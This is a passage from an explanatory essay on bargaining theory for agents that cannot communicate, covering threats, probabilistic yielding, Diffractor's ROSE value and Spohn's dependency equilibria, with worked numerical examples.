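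Both drivers have applied the test correctly. If we assume the second driver will swerve, going straight is the first driver's best reply, so it isn't a threat. If we assume the second driver will go straight, the first driver loses 10 by not swerving, so going straight is a threat. The answer depends on whose choice we treat as settled first, and here neither is settled. A right of way would solve the problem by supplying a default. Without one, the symmetry of the game suggests that both should swerve, but this helps only if both drivers see it that way.

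The case for refusing a3 has the same difficulty. If player 2 were going to play a3 unless player 1 paid, and nothing could influence player 2, player 1 would do best to pay. Player 1 would therefore not refuse if player 2 couldn't respond, so by that test its refusal is also a threat.

The commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* argues that a harsh fallback can be a legitimate part of a policy chosen in advance. The case for refusing threats also depends on judging the policy in advance, because once refusal has failed to deter a threat, player 1 gets −3 instead of the 2.5 it could have had by giving in. So one can't consistently defend refusal as a good policy but dismiss the fallback a3 because carrying it out doesn't benefit the player.

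Some other factor has to decide between the two policies, and it may not favour the victim. If both players hold firm, player 1 gets 5.5 less than it would by yielding, while player 2 gets only 1 less than it would by dropping the threat and playing a2. Each player would like to commit first, which can lead to a race.

### Giving in some of the time

Player 1 could also give in only some of the time, rarely enough that the other player gains nothing by threatening it. Yudkowsky's 2013 post describes a version of this idea without randomness. Suppose you think 12 each is fair in the four-round game, and the other agent thinks 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. You can agree to an outcome that gives you 10 and the other agent 11. Both of you do better than the 8 each you would get by always defecting, and the other agent hasn't profited from its view of fairness, because your fair outcome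 would have given it 12.

Yudkowsky later applied this to take-it-or-leave-it offers, using chance instead of an intermediate bargain. Suppose one person proposes how to divide 100 dollars with another, and both get nothing if the second person rejects the proposal. A fair split is 50 each, but the first person demands 60. If the second accepts with probability *p*, the first gets 60*p* dollars on average. This is less than 50 if *p* is less than 5/6, so the second person accepts with a probability just under 5/6. They would accept a demand for 90 with a probability just under 5/9. If the first person demands 60 anyway, the second still gets about 33 dollars on average, but would get nothing by always refusing.

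The probability has to be slightly under 5/6 because at exactly 5/6 the first person would do equally well with either proposal. A commenter on the 2013 post calls agents "pirates" if they break such ties by choosing whatever is worse for the other side.

To extend the rule to threats, let *f* be what the other side gets from a fair deal, *D* what it gets if you yield to its demand, and *r* what it gets if you refuse and it carries out the threat. The threat doesn't pay if

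*pD* + (1 − *p*)*r* < *f*, or *p* < (*f* − *r*) / (*D* − *r*).

All three numbers are utilities of the same agent, so the rule doesn't require comparing one agent's utility with another's. In the running game, *f* is 4, *D* is 4.75 and *r* is 2, so the limit is 8/11, the 73% at which committing to a3 stops being worthwhile. If player 2 makes the threat anyway, player 1 gets 2.5 about eight times out of eleven and −3 the other three, for an average of about 1.

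The table shows player 1's average payoff under each policy if some of the agents it faces always threaten and the others threaten only when threatening benefits them.

| Agents who threaten regardless | Always yield | Never yield | Yield just under 8/11 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Here, yielding some of the time is never worse than always refusing, and it is better than always yielding as long as fewer than half of the agents are impossible to deter. In Chicken, the limit is 11/12. If each driver thinks the other is demanding the road, and each independently swerves with a probability of about 11/12, they crash less than 1% of the time.

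These figures apply if player 2 would get 4 without the threat. If talks would otherwise fail and leave the players at (3, 3), the limit on how often player 1 can yield falls to 4/11, and player 1's average payoff if player 2 threatens anyway falls to −1. Player 1 also has to know player 2's payoff from a3. If that payoff is 2.9 instead of 2, yielding 8/11 of the time gives player 2 about 4.25 on average, so player 2 gains by making the threat. An agent that is unsure of the other side's payoffs should yield less often.

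The rule does little to protect the target when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have 10,000 dollars each, and Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of 500 dollars to herself. She demands 1,000 dollars. Bob can pay with a probability of just under 1/3 without making the threat profitable, because Alice would gain 1,000 dollars if he paid and lose 500 if he didn't. If she makes the threat anyway, he is left with about 3,000 dollars on average. If destroying his money cost her only 10 dollars, he could pay no more than about 1% of the time. If it cost her nothing, any chance of payment would give her a reason to make the threat.

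Yudkowsky adds that the calculation must include the other side's opportunities elsewhere. Selling half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. Similarly, in the 100-dollar example, if the person demanding 60 dollars can try someone else after a refusal, each of the two people asked must accept with a probability below about 59% to make the demand unprofitable.

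### Threats without contact

In ECL, no agent observes what the others do, so nobody issues a threat and nobody can punish a refusal. Player 2 chooses its column once, and a3 hurts player 1 whether or not player 1 was willing to yield. Player 1 has a reason to yield only if it takes its own refusal as evidence that player 2 plays a3.

Treutlein proves that such beliefs can be coherent, as the running game illustrates. Player 1 gets 2.5 from the threat-based deal but at most −3 if player 2 plays a3. Player 2 gets 4.75 from the deal but at most 3 if player 1 plays b2. If each believes that abandoning the deal would be evidence that the other plays its threat action, both do best to keep to the deal. But the proof doesn't show that they have reason to believe this. Similar agents have some reason to expect that if one of them refuses to cooperate, the others will also refuse and pursue their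 own values, which for player 2 means playing a2. It is much harder to see why player 1's refusal should be evidence that player 2 plays a3, which hurts both of them.

Treutlein writes that coercion should not be relevant to ECL, since there are no explicit threats. But he adds that threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining does, even though nobody in ECL bargains. An agent searching for a rule that others are likely to find could come across Nash's threat point, which follows from axioms and is unique for two players. If an agent in player 1's position concludes that others have found the same rule, it may accept 2.5 even though nobody has threatened it. Treutlein leaves open whether threats should affect the choice of compromise, but says that if the other side commits to a threat, one shouldn't use that threat as the disagreement point when calculating the gains from trade.

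Evidential reasoning gives agents some reason to avoid threat points. Suppose an agent expects others to choose the same kind of disagreement point as it does, and thinks itself equally likely to be in either player's position. If everyone uses threat points, its expected payoff is the average of 2.5 and 4.75, or about 3.6. If everyone uses the equilibrium instead, its expected payoff is 4. But an agent that knows it is in player 2's position would prefer everyone to use threat points, so the argument works only for agents who choose as if they didn't know their position.

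Nguyen and Aldred take no position on threats in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, but they propose a form of cooperation that seems to give agents little reason to make them. Each agent commits to doing its best for the combined values of everyone it cooperates with. They hope that very different agents will find this commitment natural, even if their available actions have little in common. An agent that kept the commitment would have no reason to take an action like a3, which is bad for everyone. But the agents still have to decide how much weight to give each set of values. If they base the weights on a threat point, the values of those who could do the most harm will still get more weight.

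Threats fit easily into acausal trade because acausal traders follow conditional policies. "I do this for you if you do that for me" needs little change to become "I do this to you unless you do that for me". For such a threat to work, the victim has to predict the demand, and the threatener has to predict that the victim will yield. A victim who could predict the threatener in detail would detect a bluff, just as a trader would detect an intention to cheat, so the threatener must be prepared to carry out the threat. If the threatener is prepared, the victim can predict that too, which makes the threat more credible than most threats between people.

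A threat can affect the victim only if the victim models the threatener, so the victim has a defence that people usually lack. It could avoid modelling agents who might threaten it, although it may also lose trading partners this way, since it can't always know in advance whether an agent will threaten or trade. It could instead model them and ignore their demands, which is a policy of refusal. If it were known to give in, it might face demands from a great many agents it could imagine, and each concession would give others a reason to make demands. But the threatener can adopt a policy of ignoring refusals. As in Chicken, each side can then treat its own policy as the fixed one, and distant agents have no shared clock to show who committed first.

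Accurate prediction can also defeat the policy of yielding at random. The policy deters player 2 only if player 2 can predict the probability but not the result. Suppose player 1's program computes the random number that decides whether it yields, and player 2 can simulate that program exactly. Player 2 will then make the threat only when player 1 is going to yield, and settle for (4, 4) the rest of the time. Player 1 gets about 2.9 on average, compared with 4 if it had always refused. An agent that others can simulate exactly needs a source of randomness they can't reproduce, or it has to refuse every time.

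## Can a bargaining solution give threats no reward?

An agent that refuses threats is harmed whenever its policy fails to deter one. Agents would face fewer threats if they divided their gains by a rule that gave nobody a larger share for being able to harm others. In 2022, Diffractor proposed a rule with this aim, the ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value, to replace the coco value. It removes the gain from some threats, but not all.

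### When only one player can act

Like the coco value, the ROSE value starts from two players who can pay each other in a common currency. In the simplest case, Bob chooses among several options and Alice can only pay him. Suppose he has these three:

| Bob's option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0 | 5 |
| Generous | 8 | 2 |
| Spiteful | −6 | 3 |

The generous option has the largest total, 10, so the players should choose it and then agree on a payment. Under the coco value, Bob uses the spiteful option as his threat, because it puts him 9 units ahead of Alice. Alice ends up with 0.5 and Bob with 9.5.

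The fallback proposed in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* would be Bob's favourite option, since that is what he would really do without a deal. Splitting the remaining 5 units equally gives Alice 2.5 and Bob 7.5. The spiteful option has no effect as long as Bob likes it less than his favourite. If its value to him rose from just under 5 to just over 5, the fallback would jump from (0, 5) to about (−6, 5), and Alice's share would drop from 2.5 to about −0.5. In the running game, player 2 gained a whole unit in the same way, by coming to like a3 slightly.

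Diffractor's solution is for Alice to pay Bob just enough to make the generous option as good for him as his favourite. She pays 3 units (plus a cent, to break the tie), and both end up with 5. In general, Bob gets the most he could get by pleasing himself, and Alice gets the rest of the largest total:

Bob gets max *u*_B

Alice gets max(*u*_A + *u*_B) − max *u*_B

The spiteful option does not affect either formula. If Bob came to like it slightly more than his favourite, Alice would have to give him only slightly more.

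### The five axioms

Diffractor proves that, when only Bob can act, no other division satisfies the following five axioms.

- Each player gets at least its maximin value.
- Adding an option that is equivalent to existing ones changes nothing.
- The players reach the largest total.
- Bob never does worse by having more options.
- Giving Bob buttons that destroy either player's utility, at no cost to press and whatever else he does, changes nothing.

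The last axiom is called threat resistance. The fourth resembles the axiom that Diffractor blamed for the way the coco value rewards threats, but here it covers only Bob, and Alice has no moves of her own to respond with.

The proof starts from an easier game and turns it into the real one.

1. Let Bob choose between a special button that gives both players 5 and the generous option. Bob can secure 5 by pressing the button. Alice can secure 5 by refusing to pay, since neither option gives her less. No outcome has a total above 10, so each must get exactly 5.
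2. Give Bob the buttons that destroy utility. By threat resistance, each player still gets 5.
3. Add his favourite and the spiteful option. He could already produce the same payoffs by pressing the special button and then destroying some utility, so nothing changes.
4. Take away the special button and the destructive ones, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he gets at most 5. His favourite guarantees him 5, so he gets exactly that, and Alice gets the other 5.

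Someone who thinks that threats involving no sacrifice should be rewarded will reject the axiom of threat resistance, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. The result is strong for everyone else, because only one way of dividing the gains satisfies the axioms. The argument is less complete when both players can act. Diffractor later found a similar proof for that case but thought its axioms weren't obvious enough to be satisfying.

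### Taking turns to go first

If both players can act, the rule has to specify who moves first and who responds, which the two drivers in Chicken couldn't agree on. The ROSE value gives each player the first move half the time and averages the results.

Suppose player 1 goes first and chooses *x*₁, which can be a random mixture of actions. Player 2 would respond by maximising its own payoff. Player 1 offers to pay it to maximise their total instead, and pays just enough to make that worthwhile. This leaves player 1 with

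*s*₁(*x*₁) = max(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − max *u*₂,

where both maxima are over player 2's responses to *x*₁. Player 1 chooses the *x*₁ that makes this amount largest.

Player 2 can then make an offer too. It promises player 1 the same amount for playing its part in the best outcome of the whole game, and keeps whatever is left. If *M* is the largest total in the game, player 1 gets max *s*₁ and player 2 gets *M* − max *s*₁. Averaging this with the game in which player 2 goes first gives the ROSE value:

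player 1 gets ½(*M* + max *s*₁ − max *s*₂)

player 2 gets ½(*M* + max *s*₂ − max *s*₁)

The coco value has the same form, but its players compete over who can get furthest ahead. In the solution above, each player tries to extract as much as it can for itself, so hurting the other is useful only if it helps with that.

In the running game, player 1 does best to open with b2. Player 2's selfish response is a2, which would give it 3. Player 1 gives player 2 one unit to play a1 instead, which turns (5, 2) into (4, 3). Player 2 then proposes (4, 4), where player 1 still gets 4 and player 2 gets 4 instead of 3. The result is the same if player 2 goes first and opens with a2, so the ROSE value is (4, 4).

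Column a3 makes no difference. It is never player 2's best response, and player 2 could extract only 2 units by opening with it, compared with 4 from a2. If player 2 acquired a slight taste for a3, so that b2 with a3 was worth 3.1 to it instead of 2, its ROSE value would rise only from 4 to about 4.02.

The player who goes second sees the probabilities in the other's mixture but not which action the mixture picks. A variant of matching pennies, which Diffractor credits to Alex Mennen, shows why the action has to stay hidden. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if their coins match and loses one if they don't, but she can also pass and collect 50 cents from him. Bob can hold her to 50 cents by randomising. If the second player could see the first one's coin, Alice would get 50 cents by going first and a dollar by going second, an average of 75 cents. Bob would lose more than he has to, so he would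 have no reason to accept the result.

The player who goes second could instead adopt a policy for responding to each action, chosen to influence what the first player does. The first player could then adopt a policy for responding to policies, and so on. Diffractor thinks that as the players go up these levels, both end up threatening to do as much harm as they can unless the other gives in. The ROSE value stops at the lowest level, where the second player just responds to what the first has done, because Diffractor thinks this is the only level where neither player tries to extort the other.

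This doesn't end the race to commit. In Chicken, with the earlier payoffs, each driver gets its way when it goes first, so the ROSE value is (1, 1). If player 1's car has no steering wheel, player 1 gets its way whoever goes first, and the value is (2, 0). That seems right if the car came without one, but a driver would also gain by throwing the steering wheel away, and if both did so they would crash.

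### Threats that depend on the response

Suppose Bob can choose between two options. His favourite gives Alice 1 and him 9, and the other gives Alice 6 and him 2. The total is higher with his favourite, and both the coco value and the ROSE value are (1, 9). The table shows what happens if Alice gets one extra option.

| Alice's extra option | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 9 | 1, 9 |
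| Destroy 100 of Bob's utility, whatever he does | 51, −41 | 1, 9 |
| Cut his 9 to 1 if he takes his favourite | 5, 5 | 3.5, 6.5 |
| Cut his 9 to −100 if he takes his favourite | 7, 3 | 3.5, 6.5 |

The option to destroy 100 of Bob's utility gives Alice 50 units under the coco value but nothing under the ROSE value. If Alice goes first and uses it, Bob's best response is worth 100 less to him, but the total she could share with him is also 100 lower, so she can extract only the 1 unit she already had.

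The other two options harm Bob only if he takes his favourite. If Alice goes first and uses one of them, Bob prefers the option that gives her 6 and him 2. He then offers her the same 6 to drop the threat and let him take his favourite, which leaves him with 4. If Bob goes first, he takes his favourite and gets 9, because punishing him would do Alice no good. Averaged over the two orders, Alice gets 3.5 and Bob gets 6.5, so a threat that depends on the victim's response still benefits the threatener.

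A harsher punishment doesn't get Alice more, since she needs only enough to put Bob off his favourite. Without being paid, she could get at most 6, and she already gets that when she goes first. Diffractor gives the example of a threat that would gain the threatener 10 dollars and cost the victim 100 if carried out. The victim would pay about 10 dollars to avoid it, whereas the coco value would give the threatener more for a greater harm. If both sides became very good at such threats, each would get its way when it went first, so each would have a roughly even chance of winning outright.

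One commenter on the proposal argues that a rule shouldn't also try to resist these threats, using the example of a thief who could take a householder's gold. Punishing someone only if they steal is also a conditional threat. Suppose the gold is worth 5 to Alice and 7 to Bob, and Bob can either leave it with her or take it. If Alice could defend the house so well that she kept the gold and Bob gained nothing by trying to take it, the ROSE value would be (6, 4). Bob would get the gold, because he has more use for it, and would pay Alice the full 5 units it was worth to her, which seems reasonable.

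If Alice can only punish Bob after he has taken the gold, she gets 3.5, which is half of the 5 units of compensation plus the 1 unit she has even without the gold. If she can do nothing, she gets 1, and Bob keeps the gold without paying. The ROSE value depends only on what each player can do, not on their rights, so it may reward conditional threats too little as well as too much, depending on who had a right to what.

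### More than two players

Kalai and Kalai's rule extends to many players by dividing them into opposing teams. Diffractor first tried this with the ROSE value, treating each pair of teams as two large players and then giving each player its Shapley value, which is the average amount the player adds to a team's value when members join one at a time in random order.

This failed on an example in which nine people share a house with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it. The bomb is treated as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The housemates get nothing if it explodes and a great deal if it doesn't. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it should get at least 0.

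If the bomb joins a team when there are housemates on both sides, its new team has to pay the dollar that keeps it from exploding, which the other team would otherwise have paid. The bomb therefore lowers its team's value by 1. It avoids this only if it joins first or last, which happens a fifth of the time with ten players, so its Shapley value is −0.8. With more housemates, the value gets closer to −1. The bomb would do better by exploding, which would kill everyone in the house and end the deal. A person who had to give up a dollar for the others' benefit would have the same reason to walk out.

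The fix is to put all the players in a random order instead of grouping them into two teams. Suppose the order is Alice, Bob, Carol. Carol goes last and would do whatever suits her. Bob foresees this and works out what he could get by paying her to cooperate with him. Alice foresees Bob's plan and works out what she could get if she paid Bob to join her and the two of them then paid Carol.

The players then look for improvements in the opposite direction. Bob promises Alice the amount she could extract, finds a plan that is better for the two of them together, and keeps the difference. Carol promises the pair their combined amount, finds the plan with the largest total for all three, and keeps what remains. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over all possible orders.

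The calculation for *n* players follows the same steps. Write *V*(*a*…*b*) for what the players from position *a* to position *b* can get together, given what everyone before *b* has done. Then

*V*(*a*…*b*) = max[*V*(*a*…*b*+1) − *V*(*b*+1)],

where the maximum is over the actions of player *b*. They can bring in the next player, but have to pay it what it could get without them. For the last player, *V*(*a*…*n*) is simply the largest total utility that players *a* to *n* can reach. In a given order, player *b* collects the most that players 1 to *b* can get, minus the most that players 1 to *b* − 1 can get.

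Diffractor proves that under this rule, no player gets less than its maximin value or more than its highest payoff in the game without payments. Both are 0 for the bomb, so it gets 0, which means that someone puts in the dollar. Players still gain nothing from buttons that destroy utility whatever the others do, however many people the buttons could hurt. A weapon that would bring in 50,000 dollars from a hundred victims under the coco value brings in nothing under this rule.

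The division is also continuous. A small change in everyone's payoffs changes each player's share by at most a fixed multiple of that change, though Diffractor believes the multiple grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Agents who can't pay each other

Agents without contact have no common currency in which to pay each other. Diffractor adapts the ROSE value to them with the method that connects the coco value to Nash's threat solution. The method starts from a point on the Pareto frontier and uses the frontier's slope there as an exchange rate between the players' utilities. It then calculates the ROSE value as if the players could pay each other at that rate. If the result is the starting point, the players can reach it without payments, and it is a ROSE equilibrium.

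Additive separability makes the ROSE value easy to calculate for Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units of a resource. Their game is equivalent to two games played side by side, one in which only Alice acts and one in which only Bob does. Diffractor proves that the ROSE value of games combined in this way is the sum of their separate ROSE values. Each player therefore gets the most it could produce for itself in its own region, plus all the gains from cooperation in the other's region.

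If one unit of Bob's utility is worth *w* of Alice's, this gives Bob √10 + *w*/2. Without payments, when both use the weight *w*, he gets 2*w*. Bob's two amounts are equal when *w* is about 2.11, and so are Alice's. Each of them then spends about 2.22 units on Bob's aims, which gives Alice 10.56 and Bob 4.22. Under the Nash solution measured from (10, √10), Alice gets 11.31 and Bob 3.84. Bob does better under the ROSE value because Alice has more resources to help him with, and the rule compensates her only for what she gives up at home.

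If Bob can also make something Alice hates, and each unit he spends on it lowers her utility by 10, Nash's threat solution gives her 0 and him 7.63. The ROSE equilibrium stays at (10.56, 4.22), because the new option raises neither what Bob can achieve for himself nor the largest total in his region. The same argument works for any harmful option that raises neither. If utilities are additively separable, the effect of one agent's action can't depend on what the other does, so conditional threats are impossible. The ROSE value therefore resists threats more fully in two-player ECL with separable utilities than it does in general.

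In acausal trade, however, agents follow conditional policies. These policies aren't separable even if the agents live in disconnected regions and their actions are separable, so conditional threats can again benefit the threatener.

Giving up payments also brings back the problem of choosing between solutions. In the running game, (4, 4) is a ROSE equilibrium, but so are (3, 4.5) and (4.5, 3). At (3, 4.5), the frontier's slope makes one unit of player 2's utility worth two of player 1's, and at that rate the formula gives exactly those payoffs. Player 1 then gains nothing over the Nash equilibrium. Column a3 doesn't cause the multiple equilibria, since all three remain if we remove it.

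In other games, there might be no ROSE equilibrium. Diffractor proves that equilibria exist for any rule that meets six conditions, but the ROSE value fails one of them. That condition requires that a player still get a positive amount for whatever it can do for others as its weight shrinks to zero. Under the ROSE value, the others give the player only the minimum needed to secure its help, and that minimum shrinks to zero along with its weight. Diffractor expects that a more careful proof would work, but hasn't found one.

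### The baker who makes no profit

The same tendency to pay only the minimum gives an awkward result in ordinary trade. A commenter gives the example of Bob, a baker who has no use for a loaf himself and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays him one cent, however much she wants the loaf. The commenter asks how an honest baker is supposed to make a living.

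Things improve a little if Bob phones Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and she wants the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 if she does. Bob now covers his costs, but his average profit is still only a cent.

It is hard to design a rule that ignores costless threats but still rewards people for giving away things they don't need. Suppose Bob has a loaf he doesn't need that is worth 5 dollars to Alice, so her payoff is 5 if she gets it and 0 if she doesn't. Subtracting 5 from both payoffs makes them 0 and -5, as if Bob had a button that would take 5 dollars from Alice and have no effect on him. Adding or subtracting a constant shouldn't affect a bargain, because utilities have no natural zero. So a rule that rewards Bob for handing over the loaf must also reward him for not pressing the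 button. To treat the two cases differently, the rule would need a default that specifies whether Alice was entitled to the loaf.

Diffractor also says that when a seller values a widget at 5 dollars and a buyer values it at 13, the ROSE value splits the gains evenly, at a price of 9 dollars. Unlike Alice and the baker, the seller and the buyer can each insist on a price. If the seller goes first, she can refuse to sell for less than 13, and the buyer's only alternative is to go without. If the buyer goes first, he can refuse to pay more than 5. The average of these two prices is 9. Alice and the baker would also split the value of the loaf evenly if each could name a price and refuse any other.

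The answer depends on how one describes the game. If Bob can only give the bread or throw it away, he earns a cent. If he can also refuse to sell below a certain price, he earns half of what the bread is worth. But refusing to sell bread he would otherwise throw away is effectively a conditional threat. The feature of the rule that rewards conditional threats also lets Bob earn more than a cent.

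### ROSE points

In a pure bargaining problem, every outcome requires both players to agree, and they get *d* if they don't. Let *h*₁ be the most player 1 could get without pushing player 2 below *d*, and define *h*₂ likewise. A ROSE point is a point on the frontier where the players fall short of *h*₁ and *h*₂ by the same amount, measured at the exchange rate given by the frontier's slope there:

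*a*₁(*h*₁ − *x*₁) = *a*₂(*h*₂ − *x*₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weights that convert each player's utility into the imaginary currency. The Nash solution satisfies a similar equation with *x*₁ − *d*₁ and *x*₂ − *d*₂ in place of the shortfalls, so it splits the gains over *d* equally at that exchange rate. A ROSE point splits the sacrifices equally instead. In this it resembles the equal sacrifice solution, which did best in Anbarci and colleagues' symmetric models of arming.

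The disagreement point affects a ROSE point only by limiting how much each player could ask for. In the running game with *d* at (−3, 2), each player could ask for up to 5. Lowering *d* to (−100, −100) wouldn't raise either limit, since no outcome gives either player more than 5. Diffractor says that if two people have settled on a ROSE point and then learn that failing to agree means being eaten by sharks, they should keep the same deal. The exception is when the old *d* had stopped one of them from asking for more.

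Player 2's commitment to a3 moves *d* from (3, 3) to (−3, 2) and raises both limits from 4.5 to 5. The point (4, 4) is a ROSE point both before and after the commitment. Under the Nash solution, the same commitment would move the outcome from (4, 4) to (2.5, 4.75).

ROSE points are also at least as good for both players as flipping a coin and letting the winner pick its favourite outcome among those that give the loser at least its disagreement utility. With *d* at (−3, 2) in the running game, player 1 would pick (5, 2) and player 2 would pick (2, 5), so each player expects 3.5. Player 1 gets less than this under both the Nash solution (2.5) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (3.29).

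The line that touches the frontier at a ROSE point shows why these points do better. The point lies halfway between where the line reaches *h*₁ and where it reaches *h*₂. The frontier never rises above the line, so at each of these two places, the player who isn't getting its way does at least as well as it would if the other player dictated the outcome. The halfway point is therefore at least as good for both players as a fair coin flip over who dictates. Diffractor suggests testing deals in real negotiations by whether both sides prefer them to this coin flip. The coin flip also has the advantage that nobody gains by lying about their favourite outcome.

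### Choosing among several points

A bargaining problem can have more than one ROSE point. With *d* at (3, 3), the running game has three, at (3.75, 4.125), (4, 4) and (4.125, 3.75). With *d* at (−3, 2), the outer two move further apart, to (3.5, 4.25) and (4.25, 3.5). So a3 doesn't affect the middle point, but it widens the range over which the players can disagree. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, by contrast, each pick a single outcome once *d* is fixed.

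Diffractor suggests that players who disagree about which ROSE point to choose should bargain again. They first agree that, even if the new round fails, each player will get at least as much as at its least favorite ROSE point. This gives them a better disagreement point, which brings the new ROSE points closer together. In the running game, the disagreement point moves from (3, 3) to (3.75, 3.75), and then to about (3.94, 3.94). Each round reduces the distance to (4, 4) by three quarters.

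A commenter objects that the players get closer to the frontier but never reach it, so an obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything unless they get the last small slice. Diffractor replies that if talks fail in the third round, the players fall back on what they had already agreed, which is close to the frontier. They could also stop after ten rounds and lose almost nothing. This works only if the earlier agreements still hold after a later round fails and an obstinate player cannot undo them.

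Diffractor hasn't proved that the rounds converge in general, or worked out exactly what the disagreement points should be with more than two players. Part of the difficulty is extending Yudkowsky's policy of not letting others profit from demanding more than you think is fair to larger groups. The post *Cooperative Oracles* formalises that policy for any number of players by giving each one a set of outcomes that it considers fair. This is a possible starting point, but it takes those sets as given, so it doesn't determine which ROSE point each player should regard as fair.

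Agents without contact can't hold further rounds, but each could work out where the rounds would lead. In the running game, they would all arrive at (4, 4). They would have to start from the same *d* and use the same procedure, and in a less symmetrical game they would have no obvious answer to check their result against.

### Since the ROSE value

In a comment on the original proposal, Diffractor announced a possible successor that would also resist conditional threats, but it turned out to have the same weakness. Diffractor then described another candidate that "provably evades the conditional-threat issue", but said it still needed a lot of work. No full account of it seems to have appeared. Diffractor's later posts are about decision theory and robust optimisation, not bargaining.

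Research on cooperative games has mostly continued to treat threats as a source of bargaining power. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) studies games whose state changes over time and whose players can pay each other. Building on a 2018 theory of threats between coalitions by Kohlberg and Neyman, it shows that five axioms determine a unique way to divide the payoffs. One of these axioms, concerning "balanced threats", makes a player's share depend partly on their power to threaten. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) studies when stable outcomes exist if coalitions can wage war, issue threats or impose vetoes on one another, but it doesn't try to make the threats worthless.

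Treutlein, writing with ECL in mind, suggests another way to keep threats out through the choice of *d*. For each player, *d* would be the most it could get if the others chose whichever Pareto-optimal response was worst for it. If Bob spends resources on something Alice hates and gains nothing from it, he could have used them to make someone better off, so his action isn't Pareto optimal and doesn't count. In the resource example, *d* would stay at (10, √10) however efficiently Bob could harm Alice. The harm would still count if Bob, or anyone else in the bargain, valued it for its own sake.

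## Would any agent or group do better by leaving the agreement?

Treutlein proposed this disagreement point to make agreements stable as well as to keep threats out. Nobody can enforce a bargain between agents who have no contact, so it holds only if each agent expects to do worse by abandoning it. An agent might leave on its own or make a separate deal with some of the others. Suitable beliefs can always deter a single agent from leaving the Nash solution, but some groups can do better by making a separate deal.

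### Leaving alone

At a Nash equilibrium, as Spohn and Radzvilas explain in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, each player treats the players' choices as no evidence about one another. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, drops that assumption. He starts from a joint probability distribution *p* over everyone's actions. For each action *a* that a player might take, *p* determines how likely each action *b* of the other player is, given *a*. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every action *a* that the player takes with positive probability and every alternative *a*′,

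Σ p(b|a) u(a,b) ≥ Σ p(b|a′) u(a′,b),

where the sums run over the other player's actions, and the same holds for the other player.

The first two columns of the running game are the prisoner's dilemma of the two copies. Suppose each player cooperates half the time, and their choices match with probability 3/4. Cooperating then gives 4 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 3.5, and defecting gives 3 × 3/4 + 5 × 1/4 = 3.5. Neither action is better than the other, so this is a dependency equilibrium. It belongs to a continuous family that Spohn found. Each player cooperates with probability *x*, and the other cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2 if it does and *x*/2 if it doesn't. Both players get 3 + *x*, so the family runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. (His own payoffs are all two units lower.)

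At the cooperative end, nobody defects, so the distribution doesn't determine what defecting would indicate. Spohn therefore asks for a sequence of distributions that approaches the equilibrium and gives every action some probability. In Treutlein's version, it is enough to put a probability of 1 − 1/*r* on mutual cooperation and 1/*r* on mutual defection, and let *r* grow. A player that defects can then be sure that the other defects too, so it expects a payoff of 3 instead of 4. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition for actions that nobody takes, under which some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria.

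Under Spohn's definition, any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein's full theorem doesn't require the fallback to be a Nash equilibrium. An agreement is a dependency equilibrium if there is some fallback action for each agent such that every agent gets at least as much from the agreement as it could get by responding optimally to the others' fallback actions. As before, an agent who breaks the agreement expects the others to play their fallback actions.

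The Nash solution meets this condition whether the disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium or the threat point. In the threat point case, suppose an agent could get more than its share of the bargain by replying differently to the others' threats. If it had committed to that reply as its own threat, its disagreement utility would have been higher than its present share. The Nash solution never gives an agent less than its disagreement utility, so the agent would have got a better bargain. This means its original threat wasn't its best one, which contradicts the assumption that the disagreement point was the threat point.

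### How much does this prove?

This is weak support for the Nash solution, because the test excludes very little. In the running game, suppose the fallback is b2 and a3. Player 1 gets −3 from its best reply to a3, and player 2 gets 3 from its best reply to b2, so the outcome (2, 5) passes the test, although player 1 would do better at the Nash equilibrium. More generally, *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) reports that in a typical game the Nash equilibria are isolated points, but the algebraic set that contains the dependency equilibria has many dimensions.

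The theorem also relies on rather extreme beliefs. An agent that departs from the agreement, however slightly, has to expect the others to abandon it completely. In the Nash solution for Alice and Bob, Bob spends 3.15 of his 5 units on Alice's aims, and she spends 1.85 of her 10 on his. If he gave 3.1 instead, he would have to expect nothing from her. It seems at least as natural for Bob to think that if he gives 10% less than agreed, Alice is probably giving 10% less too. In that case he should give less, because doing so would raise his utility from 3.84 to 3.90. His contribution is larger than hers, so he saves more than he loses. The Nash solution therefore isn't stable under these beliefs.

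An agent's choice could indicate something about the others' choices because, as Spohn argues, the players' decisions may have a common cause, such as the way their situations arose. This is his response to a problem with dependency equilibria, which is that there seems to be a causal loop if each player's action depends on the other's. He had the idea for these equilibria 24 years before he published it, but set it aside because he doubted that it made sense. A player can break the link between the decisions, in which case it defects, or maintain it and have a reason to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, recovers dependency equilibria by giving the agents a correlation device.

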